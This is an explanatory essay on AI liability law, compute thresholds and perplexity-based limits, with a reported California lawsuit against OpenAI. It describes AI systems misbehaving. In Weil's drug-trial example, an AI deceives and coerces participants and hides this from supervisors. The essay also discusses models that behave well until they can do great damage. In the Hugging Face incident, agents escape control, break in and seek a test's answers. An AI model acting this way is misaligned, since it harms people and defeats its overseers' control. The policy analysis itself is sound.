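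The simplest change is strict liability, under which people must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. American law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of keeping a tiger and blasting with dynamite. Courts could put the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems in the same category, or a legislature could tell them to.

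Weil would also add punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's own loss, when a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. His reason is that nobody can sue after human extinction, and a court can't collect trillions of dollars from a bankrupt company.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants, so each gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

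Current law would make this very difficult. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them far exceed the compensation. Here they would be 200 times as large. No court has based such an award on harm that never happened, according to Weil's summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

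The third change is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. Weil was scheduled to present the same three measures in a talk in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026), so he still seems to support all of them.

### How common near misses would have to be

The $2 billion in Weil's example equals the expected cost of the catastrophe only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the near miss had a 10% chance of happening, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay $200 million. The award would have to be ten times as large to make up the difference, and for less likely near misses it would eventually be more than the company could pay.

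Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the victims could collect at most $50 billion after a catastrophe, so the firm's expected payout is at most $50 million, or 1% of the expected harm. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the firm more than it saved.

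Near-miss damages would have to add the missing $4.95 billion to the firm's expected payout. These damages also can't exceed the $50 billion the firm has, so near misses would need a probability of at least 4.95/50, or 9.9%, 99 times that of the catastrophe. If the probability were 20%, an award of $24.75 billion would be enough. If it were 1%, even an award of the full $50 billion would add only $500 million, leaving about nine-tenths of the gap.

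The result depends heavily on how much money the victims can reach. The table keeps the same catastrophe and changes only that amount.

| Money available to pay damages | Expected payout for the catastrophe | Near-miss probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | 49.9% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | 9.9% |
| $150 billion | $150 million | 3.2% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.4% |

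Weil's method could work well for a company as rich as the largest technology firms but badly for a start-up. A firm with less than about $5 billion couldn't pay enough even if a near miss were certain. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, because the firm would have to pay ordinary compensation from the same money.

Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if near misses are rare, and how common they are is an empirical question. They may be rare in the scenario that worries many safety researchers most, in which a model behaves well until it can do great damage. The system in the clinical trial showed early on that it was unsafe, perhaps because its goals were narrow, but a system that waited for a better opportunity might not.

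Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A developer could train away the clumsy deceptions that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying problem. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This rule is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate that reduction.

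The jury's estimates would be rough. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. He argues that errors don't matter much if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low, but that isn't quite true when a firm can go bankrupt. Suppose the right award is $40 billion, and half of all juries say $20 billion while the other half say $60 billion. A firm worth $50 billion would pay $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion. Bankruptcy caps the high awards but not the low ones, so firms would on average pay too little.

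### Whether insurers could fill the gap

Weil's insurance requirement would bar a developer from deploying a model unless it could get an affordable policy or persuade investors to put up the money instead. Premiums would make the developer pay for risk before any lawsuit. The requirement would also restrain an executive who thought the danger was imaginary, because the insurer would also have to be convinced. Weil admits that this makes his scheme a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. The insurer would do much the same job as a licensing office, but with its own money at stake.

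It is uncertain how much insurers could cover. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. His original paper had assumed that up to $1 trillion might be insurable. In the interview he preferred to start with a low limit and let developers show they could buy more.

A $10 billion policy would give the insurer little reason to care about the $5 trillion catastrophe in the example, because the insurer could lose at most $10 billion. A 1 in 1,000 risk would add about $10 million to a fair premium. The insurer would care much more about near misses if the law attached large damages to them and the policy covered those damages. A 10% chance of a near miss could then bring its expected cost to $1 billion. Insurance therefore depends on near-miss damages at least as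 much as the reverse.

Insurance against AI catastrophes is also hard to price. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past claims, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can put reliable numbers on the worst AI risks, and the same doubt applies to insurers. An insurer could guess at a price or refuse to cover the riskiest models, which may be what Weil wants.

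Van der Merwe and his colleagues suggest a different arrangement, based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law made nuclear power companies buy insurance but capped their liability, which left the public to bear any cost above the cap. Weil thinks the Act is a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can protect the public even if the operator's liability is capped. Since nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, he wants developers to keep bearing the cost of the worst outcomes.

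A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier firms bear part of the cost of each other's catastrophes, an arrangement it calls "shared residual liability". Each firm would then have a reason to share safety techniques with its rivals and to press careless ones to improve. A Lawfare article by the same author argues that regulators may be too slow to do this themselves. But even five firms worth $50 billion each could pay only 5% of a $5 trillion loss. A careful firm might also object to paying for harm caused by a competitor it couldn't control.

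Economic theory only partly supports relying mainly on liability. In a model by Chen et al., AI products can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm, and making companies pay more than the actual cost of ordinary accidents could improve welfare. But when research could specifically target the extreme risk, no liability rule gave companies fully efficient incentives, and regulation that limited the risk could do better.

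### Causation, courts and secrecy

Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. They should be able to do this when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and leaves records. It would be much harder after a biological attack in which the attacker had used two chatbots and a textbook. If a jury thought the attacker would have succeeded without the chatbots, the developers might owe nothing.

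Several companies can also share responsibility, since one may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. Weil would apply strict liability to each company whose step was abnormally dangerous. In most American states the victim could then collect full damages from any one of these companies, and that company could seek contributions from the others.

Companies can't be held liable for some of the harms they indirectly cause. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from them, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing something unsafe. No court would make Meta pay for the harm caused by OpenAI's release.

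The critics also doubt the courts. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways nobody intended. A reply to readers in Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, makes the same complaint about judges and juries, and adds that liability shouldn't be used to radically change how companies behave. Cases also take years, and a model can become obsolete in months.

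Weil's answer on speed is fairly good. Companies respond to the damages they expect, so a statute could change their behaviour before anyone files a case. He also points out that strict liability would spare judges the technical work of deciding what reasonable care would have been. Near-miss damages would bring much of that work back, since the jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Frazier's preferred remedy was a federal moratorium on state AI rules, and Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that this would leave a regulatory vacuum.

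Ball's other main argument is that buyers and sellers should mostly settle by contract who pays when a product fails. That may be right for a business whose AI accounting software makes a mistake. But as one reader replied on Hyperdimensional, a bystander has no contract with the developer. Most victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack would be bystanders, so the argument has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

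A more worrying objection is that liability could make companies less willing to learn about their own models. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because society depends on frontier developers to discover and understand the risks. A memo that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would be strong evidence for a plaintiff, so a company's lawyers may prefer that employees not write one. Participants in the 2023 survey workshop raised a similar worry.

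Strict liability reduces this problem for ordinary compensation, since the victim doesn't have to show what the company knew. Weil's punitive damages make it worse, because they depend on how dangerous the developer should have thought the system was, and its own estimates would be the obvious evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues more optimistically that documenting risk management can make developers safer and save them money. A good record would help a careful company defend itself under negligence, but it might not help a company that had found a serious risk and released the model anyway.

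A company that publishes a model's weights could have to pay for an attack carried out years later with a modified copy. Strict liability might make insurance for open models so expensive that companies stop publishing the most capable ones. Universities and small firms that build on those models would lose the most, and they are often the groups open release is supposed to help.

Weil would reply that if an open model is that dangerous, its price should reflect the danger, and that governments can subsidise the benefits separately. But liability can also deter too little, because of indirect harms like the one in his Meta example, so he thinks open release may need direct regulation.

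### Strict liability or negligence

Scholars who agree that developers should sometimes pay for harm still disagree about the standard of liability. Weil wants strict liability because a negligence standard lets a developer do no more than follow established practice. Van der Merwe and his colleagues worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. AI may bring large benefits that the developer can't charge for, so a company that paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might innovate too little. Weil proposes rewarding those benefits with grants, prizes or tax credits.

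Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is a better standard for foundation models than strict liability, and he describes earlier scholarship as largely hostile to negligence. His view may carry unusual weight with judges. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists him as one of the two leaders of a project at the American Law Institute, and courts often follow the institute's statements of the law. Another approach, also published in Lawfare, is to treat AI as a product. The victim would then try to show that the model was defective, and the case would focus less on how the company behaved.

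Negligence may also be a stricter standard than it sounds. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, American courts consider what practice would have been reasonable, not just what is common in an industry. Voluntary safety standards can therefore acquire legal force, because a plaintiff can cite one that the developer ignored.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, but he also wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate frontier AI before harm occurs, and he calls such a system urgent. Weil would also allow direct regulation as long as it doesn't displace lawsuits. They differ mainly over whether to rely more on lawsuits or regulation. Their positions offer little support to a developer that opposes both strict liability and advance regulation.

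### What lawmakers have taken up

Lawmakers have become more interested in liability as AI agents have begun to cause trouble on their own. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models, Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps that recent incidents have made more visible. Jahangir (2026) discusses these gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with one of the politicians who want new rules.

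The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, drafted the proposal closest to Weil's strict liability. Under its model state law, developers would pay for catastrophic harm without victims having to prove negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary, the law would also void contracts that shift the cost to someone else and give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue.

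The SAFE AI Act, the bipartisan House discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this an ambitious regime. As they describe it, the rule seems to cover loss of control much better than misuse. It fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to, but it fits less well when a model helps a terrorist at his request, because he intended the result.

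The rule also wouldn't solve the bankruptcy problem by itself. The $50 billion firm in the example would still expect to pay only $50 million for its 1 in 1,000 risk. But the bill would also set federal safety standards and let the government block dangerous models. That makes it closer to the view of van der Merwe and his colleagues, who see liability as a way to fill gaps in regulation, than to Weil's plan to build the whole system around liability. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would be delayed for 18 months, and existing law would apply to any accident in the meantime.

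### California's suit against OpenAI

A California lawsuit is already testing existing law. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by about 700 of its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

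The incident looks a lot like one of Weil's near misses, because the damage was modest and it showed that a developer could lose control of many agents at once. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is also part of the test for an abnormally dangerous activity, but that test concerns physical harm, so a court might not apply it to stolen data.

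California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued, rather than damages of the kind Weil proposes.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two entities, the penalties would total $400,000. Reaching $1 billion would take 400,000 violations. The court could instead count, for example, misleading statements to the public, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Still, these penalties depend on what the company did wrong, not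 on how much worse the attack could have been.

Binding orders could matter more than the money. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. If it wins, a judge may have to decide how well a company must isolate its test systems from the internet, a technical decision of the kind Frazier doesn't trust judges to make. But the state can act before anyone suffers a large loss. Weil's punitive damages require an injured plaintiff, and many of the 80 incidents may not have injured anyone outside OpenAI.

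OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because a common practice can still be unreasonable, and no defence under strict liability. It could be a stronger defence here if the court has to decide whether OpenAI's practices were unfair.

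The suit also bears on Ramakrishnan's fear that liability encourages secrecy. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about the rest. Other developers may decide to record and admit less. But California is suing partly over what OpenAI allegedly concealed, so if the state wins, concealing incidents will also carry a legal risk.

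## Whether training compute should decide who is regulated

Victims can sue any developer for carelessness, but a licensing or audit law has to say which developers it covers. The European Union and California both rely mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. Hardly anyone thinks this measures danger well. Scholars disagree about whether it is still the best way to choose which models to examine more closely, and whether the law should instead consider how much a company spends.

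### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a common estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

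Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 2.6 times as many parameters or tokens to reach California's threshold.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about ten weeks to train the model in the example. Real runs take longer because chips don't stay at full speed. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can check the developer's figure without seeing the model.

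Neither method settles what counts as training. After the main run, called pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions or to reason, which is called post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, whereas the EU AI Act's recitals suggest counting both. The choice mattered little when fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that post-training had grown to 10–20% of the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and post-training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the model over California's threshold only if post-training counts.

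Other questions about what counts as training compute are harder. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? Does the compute used to generate artificial training data count? If a model keeps learning after release, is all its use training? Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but that states might give different answers and companies might exploit the differences.

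### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mostly on practical grounds. They accept that risk estimates and tests of a model's abilities are better measures of danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a company learns how many users it has only after release. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, with little effort, and outsiders can check the figure. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly exempts small developers.

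More training compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to come with more abilities, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. Because each step is only a tendency, Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to trigger duties such as notifying the government and testing the model, and they want the test results to determine which safeguards the developer needs. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

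*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. On this view, a law could use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models to test, but not which to ban.

Heim and Koessler also say that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally get a weaker, less risky model. This is true if everything else stays the same, but it is less reassuring if the developer can make up the difference with better methods or by copying a stronger model.

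In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also defend compute thresholds. If developers above a threshold only have to register their models, a company covered by accident just has some extra paperwork, which they consider negligible compared with the risks. They are more cautious about rules that restrict deployment, which they think need careful analysis of costs and benefits and criteria that can change over time.

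This defence works well for registration, but the EU also requires evaluations, risk reduction and cybersecurity, which could cost a wrongly included company much more. It also doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold and so go unregistered. But if extra registrations cost almost nothing, lawmakers could set a much lower threshold for registration than for the expensive duties, and miss fewer models.

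### The case against fixed numbers

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a system to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

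Hooker notes that the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. She credits much of the recent progress to better data and training methods.

Hooker's examples need some care, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A model with a twentieth of the parameters but five times as much training text uses a quarter of the compute. She also tends to compare newer small models with older large ones, which is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is a poor way to compare models from the same year.

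Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how fast the compute needed for a given result falls. They combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute that the same result took in 2019. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 2.3 × 10^24 six years later, which is below both the EU's threshold and California's. However, their largest experiments used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the gains for frontier models could be quite different.

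Fixed thresholds can also end up covering too many models. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In May 2026, CSIS counted about 18 above 10^25 and 3 above 10^26. The forecast may be too high, but even half as many models would be a lot of work for a small agency.

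A regulator could have reason to raise or lower a compute threshold over time. Heim and Koessler point out that rising efficiency is a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities need less compute. But training also gets cheaper, so more small developers cross any given threshold, which favors raising it. The right choice depends on whether the models just above the threshold turn out to be dangerous, so the regulator has to test some of them.

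Hooker also argues that governments never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. These objections apply to any threshold for catastrophic risk. She points out that much smaller models already produce toxic text and leak private data, but this matters less for laws aimed at catastrophes, because other laws can deal with those harms.

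She would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that automatically covers models above a certain percentile of those released each year, and she would combine several measures in a risk index. A percentile threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals released. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the threshold on the previous year's models. An index that includes test scores has a bigger problem. It can't be calculated until the model is finished, so regulators would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive.

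Hooker wasn't independent of the industry, since she headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. In its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere draws on her essay and also asks policymakers to consider dynamic thresholds. Her arguments may still be right, but her agreement with Cohere doesn't show that the company's position is sincere.

### What the two sides still dispute

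Heim and Koessler say Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds can do and describes existing regulations inaccurately. Yet both sides call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, expect thresholds to need updating, and want to use other measures too.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) sorts writers on compute thresholds into those who support well-designed ones, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. He finds a "clear lack of consensus", but the three groups are closer than his division suggests. Heim and Koessler, whom he counts as supporters, also want tests of what models can do, and Hooker, whom he counts as an opponent, would accept a threshold that changes over time. Respondents to the thresholds survey took a similar middle position.

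Experts still disagree about what to do until something better is available. Heim and Koessler would use training compute as a crude filter, because a regulator has to know which models exist before it can test them. Hooker worries that governments have few technical staff and could waste their time on the wrong models. The answer depends partly on the duties that follow, since a poor filter does little damage if it leads to a form and a phone call, but a lot if it leads to months of testing.

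Since even Hooker proposes a trigger for closer scrutiny, a company that opposes having one at all can't cite her.

### Abilities that training compute doesn't measure

The evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened the critics' case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It did better on many tasks when it had more inference compute, the computing power used when a model is run, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and maths despite being far smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small to have been covered by SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

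Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. This gap suggests how much a model's capabilities can change after pretraining. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and inference compute. Both increased at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. On that test, models had only five attempts to submit working code and couldn't use outside tools, which may explain the difference.

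Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and can get similar abilities for much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep capable models below legal thresholds. It adds that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Someone who downloads an open model could therefore change it substantially without a large training run.

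If new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold can give the government early warning, even if it misses later copies made with less compute. But missing those copies is a serious failure if the law is meant to control everyone who has a dangerous model. The surveys and the scholars' papers mostly treat compute as a way to decide what to scrutinize, which is closer to early warning.

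### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who proposed competing private regulators, and the tort scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose deciding who is regulated by features of the company, such as its spending. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say lawmakers could count just compute spending instead.

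Once a company is covered, the duties can apply to all its frontier work. The company could report at regular intervals on any new abilities or dangerous behaviour it had found, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The law could also deal with risks that don't come from any single model, such as a company guarding a valuable training method badly, failing to notice a saboteur on its staff, or running hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

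Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. It makes sense to regulate a drug itself because what the manufacturer does after the drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it riskier. Regulators supervise banks, however, because a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

The table applies both kinds of trigger to four imaginary cases. It ignores extra conditions, such as California's revenue test.

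| Case | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Developer spends over $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large lab's biggest model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same lab's small reasoning model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by a company that spends $300 million a year | Yes | No | No |
| A copy of a stronger model, made with 10^24 FLOP by a company that spends $50 million a year | No | No | No |

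The spending trigger works best in the second case, because the law already covers the company that made the small reasoning model. It works less well than the EU's threshold in the third case. None of the triggers works in the fourth, even if the copy could help someone build a weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers. They say strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They also favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

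A law could try to close the gap by covering any model with a dangerous ability, whoever made it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities. The EU's AI Office can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, which partly addresses this problem, but only if officials find out about the model some other way.

Companies might also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. This seems a smaller problem, because courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. Inflation and rising research budgets could also make the dollar figure outdated, though probably more slowly than a figure in FLOP.

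Lawmakers can combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a law in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would impose duties on the whole company. California's SB 53 already combines compute with revenue.

The trigger a company supports can help in judging its objection to compute thresholds. A lab that spends $5 billion a year gains little by replacing a compute threshold with a $1 billion spending trigger, because the law would still cover it. If it supports that change, its criticism of compute thresholds is more likely to be sincere. Self-interest would more easily explain the same proposal from a company that spends $800 million, because the new trigger wouldn't cover it.

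### Whether to measure prediction instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The usual measure is loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers could use log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's results for 13 models, tested on OpenAI code they hadn't seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these results for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by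 about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The models' practical abilities didn't necessarily grow seven times as fast, because ability doesn't change in fixed proportion to log-perplexity.

The finding weakens the case for compute thresholds if OpenAI found ways to get more from the same compute, because a fixed number of FLOP would then be going out of date faster than before. It has little bearing on them if OpenAI mainly trained much bigger models, which a threshold would catch. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, using two years of research and the extra compute that had become available, which would be a mixture of both. This is an outsider's guess, but a graph of loss against release dates can't rule it out. The data also come from one company and a small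 test set, and the researcher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

Pachocki also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI with him, took up the idea on 30 November and called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Such limits would be much more demanding than a compute filter, because a developer that reached one would have to stop, not just report it.

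One clear advantage of limiting loss instead of compute is that the limit would keep up with improvements in pretraining, which Hooker argues fixed compute thresholds can't do. If a better method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, the FLOP count falls by half but the loss stays the same.

A threshold based on perplexity wouldn't keep up with improvements in post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing perplexity figures but says they miss at least half the picture. He notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier, so nearly all of the company's progress in between must have come from improvements that perplexity doesn't capture.

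Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this effect in open models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behaved the same way, freezing perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially if a cap pushed labs to put all their effort into post-training.

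In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would have serious drawbacks. Labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan has a commercial interest in any limit on Anthropic, but Mowshowitz, who urges Anthropic to publish more, makes the same point about post-training.

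Loss per token is also hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. A shared limit per token would stop the second developer much sooner, even though its model predicts no better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the labs would still need to use the same test text, and none of them could have trained on it.

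A model's loss has a substantial disadvantage as a legal trigger because it is harder for outsiders to check than training compute. A cloud company can check a developer's compute from its rental records. To check loss, an outsider would need access to the model as it was before post-training and a secret test that every developer accepted. An auditor or government institute could probably arrange this, but only after the law had decided which developers must cooperate.

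## The deeper reasons why independent experts disagree

Four beliefs explain much of an expert's position on licensing, audits, liability and compute thresholds: how soon severe harm could come and whether anyone could undo it, whether a regulator can be competent and resist capture, how much evidence should come before a rule, and whether concentrated power is itself a leading danger. The table shows which instruments look better to an expert who changes her mind about one of these beliefs and keeps the others.

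| Belief | One answer | What it favours | Opposite answer | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and permanence | Severe harm could come soon and be permanent | Licensing, or a government power to block models | Harm will build slowly, or people can repair it | Liability, with incident reporting |
| The regulator | Officials can judge models and resist capture | Licensing and government testers | Officials will be slow, short of staff or captured | Lawsuits, or private auditors |
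| Evidence | A credible warning is enough | Licensing, or strict duties above a compute threshold | Strict rules need strong proof | Audits and registration, which produce evidence |
| Concentrated power | It matters less than preventing a catastrophe | Licensing, even if few companies qualify | It is one of the main dangers | Liability, and rules that cover only the largest companies |

Each expert's position depends on more than one row of the table. Gabriel Weil takes the risk of human extinction seriously, which by itself would favour licensing. But he also thinks that regulators don't yet know which precautions would work, so he relies mainly on liability.

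### How soon harm could come, and whether anyone could undo it

People who expect superintelligence may see AI systems carrying out cyberattacks beyond human control as a near-term risk that needs a "revolutionary regulatory approach", according to FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). People who expect decades of gradual change think there is more time to try rules and fix the ones that fail.

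Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of licensing, made the best-known case that AI will change society gradually in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, which transformed society and did great damage. They argue that if AI is similar, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover. They favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

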